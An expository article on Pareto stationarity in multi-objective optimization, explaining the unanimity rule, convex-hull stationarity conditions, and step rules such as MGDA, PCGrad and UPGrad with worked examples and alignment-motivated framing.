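# Pareto stationarity: where an optimizer stops when every candidate utility must gain

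## Candidate utilities and the rule that every one must gain

Pareto stationarity is the condition at which an optimizer with several goals stops if it moves only when every goal gains. At a Pareto stationary point, the slopes of the goals leave no direction in which all of them rise. The idea comes from multi-objective optimization, the branch of applied mathematics for problems in which one design must do well by several measures. It is named after Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist who wrote around 1900 about changes that benefit some people and harm nobody.

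An optimizer here is any procedure that repeatedly changes something, such as the parameters of a neural network, the clauses of a contract or a position on a map, to raise a number. That number is given by a utility function, which assigns higher scores to better options. (Machine-learning papers usually minimize a loss instead, which is equivalent to maximizing its negative.) With a single utility function, the optimizer can just look for changes that raise the score. The problem is harder when several utility functions might be the right one and nobody knows how to choose among them. Each of those functions is a candidate utility, written u1, u2 and so on.

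### Where the candidates come from

One source of candidate utilities is ignorance, since people who build an AI system may want it to act on values they cannot write down in full. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) represents these values with a "true reward function", which scores outcomes by the designer's preferences. The function is too complex to codify exactly and the agent does not know it, so the paper treats it as a random draw from the set of all possible reward functions. The agent works from a proxy, which it might infer from choices between pairs of partial histories. Many functions usually fit a finite list of such choices, and each is a candidate until more evidence arrives.

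Even perfect knowledge of a person's mind might leave more than one candidate utility. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that some values have no common measure. Their example is someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to one with material security and no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and yet not be indifferent between them, which they call a preferential gap. A small bribe would settle the choice if the person were indifferent, but it might not settle it when there is a preferential gap.

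A theorem from economics represents preferences with gaps of this kind by sets of utility functions. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state it for preferences over lotteries (probability distributions on a finite set of outcomes) and credit it to Shapley and Baucells and to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. The theorem assumes the standard axioms of expected utility theory, with continuity slightly strengthened, but not completeness, the axiom that a person can rank any two options. Under these assumptions, there is a set of utility functions such that the person finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as much expected utility as q. If the preferences are complete, one function is enough. Danan and colleagues give two reasons to allow for incompleteness, and the same mathematics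 covers both: people may be truly undecided, or they may have complete preferences that an observer has only partly identified.

The candidate utilities can also belong to different people. John Harsanyi's classic 1955 aggregation theorem shows that if each person and society have complete expected-utility preferences, and society always follows a unanimous preference, then society's utility is a weighted sum of the personal ones. The theorem does not supply the weights. Danan and colleagues let society's preferences be incomplete as well. In the most incomplete case, society prefers one option to another only when everybody does.

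### Why require unanimity

To average several candidate utilities into one score, a designer needs weights and a common scale. Multiplying u1 by ten gives it more influence on the average, even though u1 still ranks every option the same way.

Another problem arises when the average comes from people's choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a game in which a robot may act, do nothing or defer to a human. The human has two utilities. When she is forced to choose between options on which they conflict, she weighs them a little differently each time, so her choices sometimes reverse and she looks error-prone to an observer. The paper shows that a robot with no uncertainty about her utility will then never defer to her. The remedy is to let her report that two options are incomparable.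 The robot then compares options only by dominance, which in its standard version means that one option does at least as well as the other by both utilities and better by one. If neither option dominates, the robot takes no action.

Staying put when two options can't be ranked is an old assumption in decision theory. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, called it inertia: a person accepts an alternative only if she prefers it to the status quo. Applied to a set of candidate utilities, inertia gives the unanimity rule, under which the optimizer accepts a move only if every utility gains. The weak form requires only that none loses and some gain. The rule uses only the sign of each change, so it needs neither weights nor a common scale, which is much of its appeal to a cautious designer.

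### Improvement, optimality and the front

A Pareto improvement is a move that raises at least one candidate utility and lowers none. It is strict if it raises all of them. The terms vary between papers. *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (2026), a paper on elections, uses "strong" for an improvement that raises every voter's utility and "weak" for one that raises at least one voter's utility and lowers no one's.

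A point is Pareto optimal if no move from it, however long, is a Pareto improvement. It is weakly Pareto optimal if no move from it is a strict improvement. Suppose u1 has reached its maximum, but u2 could still rise without lowering u1. The point is weakly Pareto optimal, because no move raises both utilities, but it is not Pareto optimal. An optimizer that requires every utility to strictly gain will still stop there.

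The Pareto-optimal points form the Pareto set, and their utility values, one number per candidate, form the Pareto front. Ye and Liu (2021), in *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent*, note that the set typically contains infinitely many points and often has m−1 dimensions for m objectives, so it is a curve for two objectives and a surface for three. Unanimity cannot rank the points of the front against each other, because moving from one to another raises some candidate utility and lowers some other. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, describe such points as not comparable.

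### The loop

With these terms, the optimizer is a short loop:

1. Propose a move from the current point.
2. Work out how the move would change each candidate utility.
3. Make the move if every candidate utility gains; otherwise stay put.
4. Go back to the start, and stop when no available move passes.

*Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) describes a simulated negotiation that ran nearly this loop. A contract had 100 clauses, each present or absent, and each of two software agents scored contracts with its own random table of bonuses and penalties for pairs of clauses. A mediator program began with a random contract and proposed flipping one random clause at a time. A "hill-climbing" agent accepted a proposal only if it scored higher than the last contract both agents had accepted. After a rejection, the mediator returned to that contract and again flipped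 a random clause. The run ended after a fixed number of proposals.

*Nonlinear Negotiation Approaches for Complex-Network Optimization* (2019) applies the same scheme, with a looser test, to choosing radio channels for Wi-Fi access points. An agent accepts any proposal that gives it at least as much utility as the last agreed one. This is slightly more permissive than the weak form of the unanimity rule because it also allows moves from which nobody gains.

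The point at which the optimizer stops depends on which changes the proposer can offer. In a typical run with two hill-climbers, Klein and colleagues' mediator found only two contracts that raised both agents' utility. Across runs, the hill-climbers finished at 73 and 74 per cent of the best score available to each. When both agents were willing to accept some losses early on, each finished at 84 per cent. So, on average, the strict loop stopped when no one-clause flip would raise both scores, even though other contracts would have.

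### Slopes, and a two-point example

Where options vary continuously, an optimizer can use gradients to choose its moves instead of proposing them at random. The gradient of a utility at a point is an arrow in the direction of fastest increase, and its length is the rate of that increase. If g1 is the gradient of u1, a short step d changes u1 by approximately the dot product g1·d, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. This is the first-order gain, the amount the step would yield if the slope stayed constant along it. It is positive when the angle between the step and the gradient is less than 90 degrees. Hu and colleagues call a direction non-conflicting when no objective gets worse to first order.

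A simple example has two candidate utilities on a plane. Let u1 be minus half the squared distance to the point (−1, 0), and u2 be minus half the squared distance to (1, 0). Each utility has its maximum, zero, at its own point and decreases equally in all directions. The gradient g1 is the vector from the current position to (−1, 0), and g2 is the vector from the current position to (1, 0).

The Pareto set of this example is the straight segment between the two peaks. Moving straight to the horizontal axis from any point off it shortens the distances to both peaks, so both utilities gain. Moving to the nearer peak from a point on the axis but outside the segment does the same. On the segment, the two distances add up to 2, the distance between the peaks, which is the smallest sum possible anywhere in the plane. A Pareto improvement from there would have to shorten one distance without lengthening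 the other, which would bring the sum below 2, so none exists.

The result also holds beyond circles. *On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems* (2018) shows that the Pareto set is a line segment whenever two quadratic objectives have the same curvature up to a constant factor. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) extends this to any number of objectives, for which the Pareto set is the convex hull of the peaks (for three peaks in a plane, normally a triangle). The same paper shows that weakly Pareto-optimal and Pareto-optimal points coincide when every objective is strictly curved, as both are here, so in this example the optimizer cannot stop where one utility could still rise without lowering the other.

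Now start the optimizer at (0.5, 2) and offer it two moves.

| Position | u1 | u2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2), the start | −3.125 | −2.125 | |
| (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | accepted |
| (−1, 1) | −0.5 | −2.5 | vetoed |

The move to (0, 1) passes because it raises u1 by 2.125 and u2 by 1.125. The move to (−1, 1) raises u1 by 2.625 but lowers u2 by 0.375. It fails, even though the gain is seven times the loss, because under the rule a gain in one utility cannot offset a loss in another.

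The vetoed move also shows that a utility can fall even when its first-order change is positive. At the start, g2 is (0.5, −2) and the step is (−1.5, −1), so the first-order gain in u2 is −0.75 + 2 = 1.25. The step is long enough for the curvature of u2 to turn that gain into a loss. A short enough step in the same direction would pass.

### The guarantee and the gap

No accepted move lowers any candidate utility, so none ends below its starting value. This holds regardless of how many moves there are, who proposes them, or whether someone halts the loop early. It also holds for any average of the candidates with non-negative weights, since such an average cannot fall unless at least one candidate does. A utility missing from the list can still fall, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the measurement of the gains.

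The guarantee also barely constrains where the optimizer ends up. On the segment, neither utility drops below −2, which is better than both starting values, so from (0.5, 2) the guarantee allows every point in the Pareto set. A proposal to jump straight to (−1, 0), where u1 is at its maximum, would pass. So would a proposal to jump straight to (1, 0), where u2 is at its maximum. The optimizer stops after either jump because no further proposal can pass, so the same candidates, start and rule can lead to opposite ends of the segment.

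One standard method picks the move with the largest worst-case gain. Ye and Liu see a key disadvantage in this method: its end point depends on the initialization and other settings in ways that are hard to control. Requiring every utility to gain rules out losses, but it doesn't determine which Pareto-optimal point the optimizer reaches. It remains open what should settle that choice, and whether settling it means judging that some values count for more than others.

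## The condition under which the optimizer stops

The optimizer could jump to either end of the segment only because somebody proposed the jump. A gradient-based optimizer uses only the slopes at its current position. It stops at a Pareto stationary point, which is defined as a point where no direction raises every candidate utility to first order. This condition can also be written in terms of weights, which makes it easy for a computer to check.

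### A shared direction or a set of weights

Take the gradients g1, …, gm of m candidate utilities at one point and draw them as arrows from a common origin. Their convex hull is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to one. For two gradients it is the line segment between the arrowheads, and for three it is normally a triangle. Exactly one of these statements is then true:

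- Some direction d has a positive dot product with every gradient, so a short enough step along d raises every candidate utility.
- The hull contains zero, so some non-negative weights w1, …, wm, summing to one, give w1g1 + … + wmgm = 0.

The statements cannot both be true. If the weighted gradients sum to zero, then for any d the weighted average of the products g1·d, …, gm·d is also zero, so the products cannot all be positive.

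To see that one of them must hold, let v be the point of the hull nearest to zero. If v is zero, the weights exist. If v is not zero, then v is a direction that raises every utility. The hull contains the line segment from v to any gradient gi, so moving from v towards gi cannot reduce the distance to zero, which means that (gi − v)·v is at least zero. So gi·v is at least v·v, which is positive. Sampaio (2025), in *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization*, gets the same result from Gordan's theorem, a classical statement about systems of linear inequalities.

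At the usual start of the two-point example, (0.5, 2), the gradients are (−1.5, −2) and (0.5, −2). The nearest point to zero on the line between them is (0, −2), whose dot product with each gradient is 4. A step straight down therefore raises both utilities, as do steps in many other directions. At (0.5, 0) the gradients are (−1.5, 0) and (0.5, 0). They point in opposite directions, and a quarter of the first plus three quarters of the second is zero.

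According to *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning and Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2021), the gradient methods of Fliege and Svaiter (2000) and Désidéri (2012) stop when such weights exist.

### Weights that nobody chose

The weights at the stopping point are the implied weights. In the two-point example they have a simple formula. At a point (x, 0) on the segment, g1 is (−1 − x, 0) and g2 is (1 − x, 0). Setting w1(1 + x) = w2(1 − x), with w1 + w2 = 1, gives

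w1 = (1 − x)/2 and w2 = (1 + x)/2.

At the midpoint of the segment, each utility has weight 0.5. At (0.5, 0) the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and at the peak of u2 they are 0 and 1.

The weights express a rate of exchange between the utilities. A tiny shift to the right from (0.5, 0) lowers u1 by three times as much as it raises u2. The loss and gain cancel only if a unit of u2 counts three times as much as a unit of u1, so the implied weight on u2 is three times the weight on u1.

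An optimizer that had maximized 0.25u1 + 0.75u2 from the outset would also have ended at (0.5, 0). Someone who saw only the end point could not tell the two optimizers apart. But the unanimous optimizer never used these weights. They depend on where it stopped, and a stop elsewhere on the segment would have produced different ones. Hu and colleagues prove a general version for smooth, concave utilities (convex losses, in their terms). If each step is a weighted average of the gradients and no utility ever falls, then the optimizer is in effect maximizing some weighted average of the utilities, though the theorem gives no way to set the weights in advance.

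There are two problems with reading the weights as a judgment of importance. First, they depend on the units of each utility. Multiplying u1 by ten changes the implied weights at (0.5, 0) to about 0.03 and 0.97, although the point and the preferences stay the same. Second, more than one set of weights may work at the same point. *Exact Pareto Optimal Search* calls an interior Pareto-optimal point regular if its m gradients span m − 1 dimensions, and only one set of weights works at a regular point. With four candidates in a plane, no point can be regular, because the gradients span at most two dimensions and three are needed.

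### Stationary and optimal points

A Pareto-optimal point is always weakly Pareto optimal, because a move that raises every utility is one kind of Pareto improvement. A weakly Pareto-optimal point is always stationary, because if some direction raised every utility to first order, a short enough step along it would raise them all. Both implications hold for any smooth utilities.

The reverse, that a stationary point is weakly Pareto optimal, requires concave utilities. A utility is concave if its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points, so it has no separate peaks with valleys between them. At a stationary point, the average of the utilities under the implied weights has zero slope. An average of concave utilities is also concave, so it is at its maximum there. A move that raised every utility would raise this average, so no such move exists and the point is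 weakly Pareto optimal. If all the implied weights are positive, the point is fully Pareto optimal, because raising even one utility without lowering the others would raise the average.

In the two-point example, the weakly optimal points are the same as the fully optimal ones, so the stationary points are exactly the points of the segment. When the utilities are not concave, a stationary point can be far worse than other points the optimizer could reach.

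### Measuring the distance, and how long it takes

Gradient methods rarely land exactly on a stationary point, so they need a measure of closeness. They usually use the length of v, the shortest vector in the hull. Sampaio calls this length the Pareto stationarity gap. It is zero at stationary points and nowhere else, and it equals the largest first-order gain that a step of length one can guarantee for every utility at once.

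In the two-point example, the gap is the distance to the segment, which is 2 at the start and 1 at (0, 1). Sampaio shows that for any number of utilities of this squared-distance form, the gap is the distance to the convex hull of the peaks. He also shows that if every utility curves downwards at a rate of at least μ in all directions, no move can raise all of them by more than the squared gap divided by 2μ. Here μ is 1, so the limit at the start is 2, and moving straight down to (0.5, 0) raises each utility by exactly that amount.

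In practice the optimizer stops when the measure falls below a tolerance. Lapucci, Mansueto and Pucci (2024) include a nonzero threshold in *Effective Front-Descent Algorithms with Convergence Guarantees* because computers work with finite precision. Their measure is minus half the squared gap, and their main experiments use a threshold of 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.00045. *Universal nonmonotone line search method for nonconvex multiobjective optimization problems* (2024) compares a test on the length of the computed step with a test on the guaranteed gain, and finds that a point that passes the gain test with tolerance ε also passes the step test with tolerance 2ε.

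The tolerance makes the stopping condition depend on the units of the utilities, a problem that unanimity seemed to avoid. The gap changes with those units, even though exact stationarity does not. For example, dividing u1 by 10,000 changes no preference, but at (0.5, 2) it reduces the length of g1 from 2.5 to 0.00025. The gap cannot be larger than the shortest gradient, so with a tolerance of 0.00045 the optimizer would stop before its first step, 2 units away from the Pareto set.

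How many steps it takes to reach a given gap depends on the shape of the utilities:

| Candidate utilities | Steps to reach a gap of ε, at worst | Price of a gap ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, any shape | proportional to 1/ε² | 100 times as many steps |
| Smooth and concave | proportional to 1/ε | 10 times as many |
| Smooth, with curvature bounded away from zero | proportional to log(1/ε) | a fixed number more |

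Hu and colleagues show that an optimizer reaches the rate in the table for utilities of any shape if every step is a weighted average of the gradients and conflicts with none of them. Sampaio proves that no method using only values and gradients has a better worst-case rate.

Sampaio proves the other two rates as limits on speed. The methods that attain them maximize a weighted average with weights that someone must fix in advance, and individual candidates can lose utility along the way. For concave utilities under a rule that lets none of them fall, Hu and colleagues prove that the shortfall in the weighted average after t steps is at most proportional to 1/t. None of these results concerns which stationary point the optimizer approaches.

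### Better points across a valley

Let a single variable x run from 0 to 4π, with u1 = sin x + 0.1x and u2 = −sin x + 0.1x. At x = 0 the slopes are 1.1 and −0.9. Because they have opposite signs, the point is stationary, with implied weights of 0.45 and 0.55. Both utilities are about 0.63 higher at x = 2π than at x = 0.

The optimizer cannot get there by short steps, because u2 falls as soon as x increases from 0, and no move shorter than about 2.85 raises both utilities. This starting point is not unusual, since the two utilities' slopes have opposite signs on about 94 per cent of the interval, and a gradient method stops at any of those points.

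*GaussianPSL* (2025) describes the same trap for problems where the Pareto-optimal points form separate pieces. A gradient method that reaches one piece stays there if every path to a better piece passes through points that worsen some objective.

The unanimity rule allows the escape. It compares only the points before and after a move, so a jump from 0 to 2π passes, but the jump is hard to find. Adhikary, Ansary and Treantă (2025), in *Global Descent Method for Non-convex Multi-objective Optimization Problems*, propose a way to search for one. Once an ordinary method has stopped, they replace the objectives with auxiliary functions that reward distance from the stopping point, follow these to a new region, and restart the ordinary method from there. The search can cross the valley, and the optimizer need not adopt any new point until every objective has improved.

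Varam and AlHajri (2026), in *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal*, instead rank the objectives, follow the gradient of the primary one as closely as possible, and require a minimum amount of first-order progress on each of the others. In their two-dimensional test, the primary loss has two valleys, and only one of them is also a minimum of the secondary loss. Five standard methods, each run from three starting points, always stopped at a stationary point where the secondary loss was still above zero. The ranked method crossed the barrier and minimized both losses.

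Varam and AlHajri use "conflict equilibrium" for a point where the optimizer stops because opposed gradients cancel, and they treat it as a failure. That judgment suits their test, where one point is best for both losses, but not the two-point example, where every interior point of the segment is a conflict equilibrium and no better point exists. Their method settles only where each objective's gradient is zero, and two utilities with different peaks have no such point. The ranked method also drops the unanimity requirement, since the primary objective can get worse when its gradient opposes the others.

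### A candidate with no slope

The optimizer stops wherever even one candidate utility is flat. Suppose the two-point example has a third utility, u3, equal to −(y − 3)² above the line y = 3 and zero below it. At (0.5, 2) the gradient of u3 is zero, so the hull contains zero, with all the weight on u3, and the point is stationary. A step down would raise u1 and u2 and leave u3 at its maximum, but the strict rule disallows the step because u3 would not gain.

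This happens even though all three utilities are concave. The start is weakly Pareto optimal, as the theory requires, but u1 and u2 could still each gain 2. Candidates like u3 are probably common, because many requirements, such as a budget, a speed limit or a safety margin, matter only once somebody breaches them.

The gradient is also zero at the bottom of a dip, where any move would raise the candidate utility. The gradient test stops the optimizer there too, whereas a test on actual values would let it continue.

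### Moves that are too coarse

An optimizer can also stop at a point that is not stationary if its available moves are too crude. For example, one at (0.5, 0.1), just above the segment, stops there if it can move only along the axes, by 0.25 at a time.

| Move | Change in u1 | Change in u2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up, to (0.5, 0.35) | −0.056 | −0.056 |
| Down, to (0.5, −0.15) | −0.006 | −0.006 |
| Left, to (0.25, 0.1) | +0.344 | −0.156 |
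| Right, to (0.75, 0.1) | −0.406 | +0.094 |

Every move fails, although the gap is 0.1. The step down overshoots the segment, and any downward step shorter than 0.2 would pass.

Taking a shorter step does not always make every utility gain. *A block coordinate descent method for nonconvex multiobjective optimization under Hölder continuity* (Santa Cruz Calderón, Matos Ascona and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that change one block of variables at a time, which takes less computation in large problems. Its simplest example amounts to the two-point example with the peaks at (−1, 0) and (0, −1) and the optimizer at the origin. A step of length t to the left raises u1 by t − t²/2 but lowers u2 by t²/2, however small t is. A step of length t straight down raises u2 by the first amount and lowers u1 by the second. A diagonal step to (−0.5, −0.5) raises both by 0.25.

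The optimizer stops because the slopes balance in each coordinate separately, but under different weights. The horizontal slopes balance if all the weight is on u2, and the vertical slopes balance if all of it is on u1. Stationarity requires one set of weights that works for all coordinates together, and here there is none. Santa Cruz Calderón and colleagues prove that, for any number of variables, some two-objective problems have whole regions of starting points from which no sequence of one-block moves that harms neither objective ever brings the optimizer closer to stationarity. They propose changing all the variables together whenever no single block offers enough progress.

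Economists found a similar obstacle in barter. Goldman and Starr (1982), in *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, describe three traders who each hold one unit of two goods:

| Trader | Holdings | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 2 per unit of A, 1 per unit of B |
| 2 | B and C | 2 per unit of B, 1 per unit of C |
| 3 | C and A | 2 per unit of C, 1 per unit of A |

Trader 1 would like to swap B for more A, but only trader 3 has A to offer, and trader 3 has no use for B. The other pairs have the same problem, so no exchange between two traders can help one without hurting the other. Goldman and Starr call such an allocation pairwise optimal. It is not Pareto optimal, because a three-way exchange raises each trader's utility from 3 to 4: trader 3 gives A to trader 1, who gives B to trader 2, who gives C to trader 3.

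Pairwise trade reaches a Pareto optimum if everybody holds some of the same valued good, which then works as money, or if one trader holds some of every good and can act as a middleman for the rest. Goldman and Starr credit these results to earlier work by Feldman and Rader, and extend both to larger trading groups. If some trader lacks at most t − 2 of the goods, exchanges among groups of up to t traders are enough to reach a Pareto optimum. Similarly, the contract negotiations of Klein and colleagues stopped short because they flipped one clause at a time, and some gains need several changes at once.

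### Adding candidates

Adding a third candidate of the same form to the two-point example, with its peak at (0.5, 4), stops the optimizer before it takes a step. At the start, (0.5, 2), the new candidate's gradient is (0, 2), and the shortest average of the other two gradients is (0, −2). The three gradients therefore cancel, with weights of 0.125, 0.375 and 0.5.

Unlike the other stops, this one misses no Pareto improvement, because the Pareto set has grown from the segment to the whole triangle between the three peaks, and the start lies inside it. The stop is early only if we consider just u1 and u2. Moving down to (0.5, 0) would raise each of them by 2 but lower u3 by 6.

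A stationary point remains stationary when a candidate is added, because the old weights still satisfy the condition if the new candidate gets weight zero. The set of stationary points therefore stays the same or grows, depending on how far the new candidate disagrees with the others. A copy of u1 leaves the set unchanged, as does a candidate of the same form with its peak on the segment. The probability the designer assigns to a candidate has no effect, so a utility given a one-in-a-million chance of being right can block a move just as any other can.

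A direction that improves every candidate utility can quickly become unlikely as more are added. As a rough illustration, suppose n utilities have gradients that point in independent random directions in a plane. All n utilities can rise together only if the gradients fit within a half-plane. The chance that the other n − 1 gradients lie within 180 degrees anticlockwise of a given one is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n gradients could be the one furthest clockwise, so the total chance is n/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is three quarters for three utilities and about 2 per cent for ten.

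A direction that raises every utility is more likely to exist when there are more dimensions. One always exists if the gradients are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) assumes in its convergence proof that the gradients of all tasks are linearly independent except at stationary points. This is plausible for a neural network with millions of parameters and a few tasks, but it cannot hold for three candidate utilities with only two parameters.

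Even then, the shared gain shrinks as candidates are added. If m gradients have length one and are at right angles to each other, a unit step can guarantee each candidate a gain of at most 1/√m. With 100 candidates, that is a tenth of the gain the step could give any one of them alone. Gradients in a large model are noisy, so a gain this small may be hard to detect.

### Looser rules

Under the weak form of the unanimity rule, no candidate may lose and at least one must gain, so a flat candidate no longer blocks a step. In the example with the penalty above y = 3, the step down is allowed because u3 stays at zero. The weak rule doesn't help with the sine waves, the coarse moves or the third peak, because some candidate loses in each of those cases.

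The weak rule also requires actual values, because slopes alone don't show every loss. At (−1, 0), the peak of u1, the gradient g1 is zero, so a step to the right leaves u1 unchanged to first order and raises u2, but a step of 0.1 actually lowers u1 by 0.005. An optimizer that applied the weak rule to slopes would accept this loss, which the rule is supposed to prevent.

A partial improvement direction improves some of the objectives, whatever happens to the rest. Lapucci and colleagues define the equivalent for losses, which they call partial descent directions. These directions often exist at stationary points, where no direction improves every objective, so an optimizer can use them to keep moving. In the sine example, following u1 alone takes x from 0 to about 1.67, while u2 falls by about 0.83. Following u2 alone from there takes x past 2.85, and between about 2.85 and 3.5 both utilities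 are higher than at the start. The optimizer has to stop in that range to end with both utilities higher, because at the next peak of u2, near 4.81, u1 is about 0.51 below its starting value.

To make such steps safe, Lapucci and colleagues keep a list of points instead of a single point. From each point, the method first takes a step that improves every objective, if there is one, and then tries partial steps. It adds a new point if no point on the list is at least as good on every objective, and it deletes a point only when a new one dominates it. So for each starting point, the list always contains a point that is at least as good on every objective, and a designer who insists on unanimity can still pick such a point at the end.

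The drawback is that the method no longer returns a single answer. In a test with 20 variables and a loose tolerance, it started with 10 points and had 11,680 after 100 rounds. Lapucci and colleagues suggest letting a knowledgeable decision maker choose among such points.

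## How the step rule selects the end point

Until an optimizer reaches a Pareto stationary point, many steps would raise every candidate utility. The unanimity rule allows all of them, and the step rule determines which one the optimizer takes. Different step rules can therefore lead from the same start to different Pareto-optimal points.

### The cone of permitted directions

A direction d passes the unanimity test to first order if g1·d, …, gm·d are all positive. Multiplying d by a positive number or adding another passing direction keeps these products positive, so the passing directions form a cone. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) calls this cone, with its boundary included, by its standard name, the dual cone of the gradients.

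With two gradients in a plane, the width of the cone is 180 degrees minus the angle between them. In the two-point example, the cone is 129 degrees wide at the usual start, (0.5, 2), 90 degrees at (0, 1) and 11 degrees at (0, 0.1), and it closes on the segment. The range of directions open to the step rule is therefore widest at the beginning, when the optimizer is far from the Pareto set.

The convergence guarantee described earlier does little to narrow the choice of step rule, and the optimizer can even switch rules during a run. Hu and colleagues did this on a standard synthetic problem, switching at random or in rotation, and the stationarity gap still went to zero.

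The same paper puts most step rules into one form. The optimizer picks the d that maximizes

S(g1·d, …, gm·d) − ½|d|²,

where S is a score that combines the first-order gains into one number. The second term limits the length of the step. Without it, longer would always be better, since doubling a step doubles every first-order gain. The rules differ mainly in S, which can be the smallest gain, the average gain or a mean based on the product of the gains.

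### Steepest common ascent

Steepest common ascent takes S to be the smallest gain among the candidates, so it chooses the step that makes that gain as large as possible. Fliege and Svaiter proposed it in this form in 2000. In 2012, Désidéri proposed a rule that looks different, which is to step along the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients. Machine-learning papers call this the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA. Hu and colleagues trace the idea back to a 1980 paper by Mukai.

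The two rules give the same step. Let v be the shortest vector in the hull, with weights w1, …, wm, so that v = w1g1 + … + wmgm. For any step d, the smallest of the gains gi·d is at most their weighted average, which is v·d. The quantity to maximize is therefore at most

v·d − ½|d|² = ½|v|² − ½|d − v|²,

which is never more than ½|v|² and reaches that value only when d = v. The step d = v does attain it, because every gi·v is at least v·v, as the proof of the convex-hull test showed. So v is the only best step.

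Optimization papers usually reach the same result differently. *A Barzilai-Borwein Descent Method for Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2022) rewrites the problem with an extra variable t, a lower bound on every gain. In terms of utilities, the problem is to maximize t − ½|d|² subject to gi·d ≥ t for every i. The weights are the multipliers on these constraints, and they sum to one because the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to t must be zero at the optimum. *Auto-conditioned Gradient Descent Methods for Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) points out that t = 0 and d = 0 always satisfy the constraints, so the best step is never worse than staying put.

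Along the shortest vector v, all candidates with positive weight also gain at the same rate. The weighted average of the gains gi·v is v·v, and no gain is smaller than v·v, so every positively weighted gain must equal v·v. Candidates whose weight is zero gain at least as fast.

For two gradients, the weight on g1 is (g2 − g1)·g2 divided by |g2 − g1|², or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the result falls outside that range. At (0.5, 2), the formula gives weights of 0.25 on g1 and 0.75 on g2, and the step points straight down. The weights stay the same as the optimizer moves down, and it stops at (0.5, 0), where each utility is 2 higher than at the start.

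This is even-handed in the sense that each candidate gets the same number of units, but the size of a unit is set by convention.

### What happens when the units change

Multiplying u2 by 3 changes no preference and leaves the cone of permitted directions the same. But the gradients at the start are now (−1.5, −2) and (1.5, −6), and the formula for the weight on g1 gives 1.14. Since a weight can't exceed 1, u1 gets all the weight. The optimizer follows g1 alone and heads for (−1, 0), the peak of u1.

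The reason is that this direction already raises the tripled u2 faster than u1, at a rate of 9.75 against 6.25. The rule favors the candidate that gains least, which on the new scale is u1. As the optimizer approaches the peak of u1, u2 rises more slowly. The two rates become equal at (0.08, 1.44), and from there the optimizer has to keep them equal. This bends its path into a circular arc of radius 2.4 centered at (2, 0), which meets the segment at (−0.4, 0).

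In the original units, u1 has now gained 2.945 and u2 only 1.145, where each gained 2 before. The implied weights at the stopping point, again in the original units, move from (0.25, 0.75) to (0.7, 0.3). Larger multipliers on u2 push the end point further left, towards (−0.6, 0), and very small ones push it right, towards (0.94, 0). With the right choice of units, the optimizer can end anywhere between those two points. (All these paths assume very short steps.)

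Scaling up a utility therefore puts it at a disadvantage. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) shows the same bias in an artificial problem with two losses on very different scales, where steepest common ascent favoured the loss with the smaller gradient. *Many-Objective Multi-Solution Transport* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) raises the concern that a small gradient often belongs to an objective that is already doing well. Its method multiplies each gradient by a weight before finding the shortest vector, and tends to give the largest weights to the objectives with the smallest losses, so that those objectives no longer dominate the step.

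A poor choice of units for the objectives can also make the path longer. Oliveira and Takahashi (2021), in *An incremental descent method for multi-objective optimization*, plot the paths for a pair of quadratic objectives multiplied by different constants. Some paths run alongside the Pareto set, past nearby solutions, and end at distant ones.

### Averaging the gradients and removing the conflict

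If S is the average gain, the best step is the average of the gradients. In the two-point example, this average points at (0, 0), the midpoint between the peaks. The average can leave the cone, however. Starting from (0.5, 2), steps along it raise both utilities until about (0.06, 0.24), after which they would lower u2.

One remedy is to replace the average with the nearest direction in the cone. Quinton and Rey call this rule DualProj and credit the idea to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's (2017) work on continual learning, where a model should learn new tasks without getting worse at old ones. In the example, the optimizer heads for the midpoint until it reaches (0.06, 0.24), then follows a circle to a point near (0.03, 0). On this last stretch u1 gains and u2 stays constant, which is all that the weak form of unanimity requires for u2.

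Other rules correct each gradient before averaging. The best known is PCGrad (Yu et al., 2020). When two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that points against the other. With two candidates, the resulting step never lowers either utility to first order.

With three or more candidates that guarantee fails, because PCGrad corrects each gradient against the others only once, and a later correction can undo an earlier one. Hu and colleagues give an example with the gradients (1, √3, 0.1), (−2, 0, 0.1) and (1, −√3, 0.1). Their horizontal parts point 120 degrees apart, and all three tilt slightly upwards, so a step straight up would help every candidate. When PCGrad takes the gradients in order, it produces a direction that hurts the first candidate, and a different order would give a different direction.

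Quinton and Rey's rule, UPGrad, avoids both problems. It finds the point of the cone nearest to each gradient and averages these points. The cone contains every average of its members, so the step never conflicts with any gradient. The order of the gradients doesn't affect the result. For two candidates, UPGrad's step has the same direction as PCGrad's.

In the two-point example, UPGrad moves toward the midpoint until the gradients start to conflict at (0.24, 0.97). From there it shortens the distances to both peaks by the same percentage and ends at (0.12, 0).

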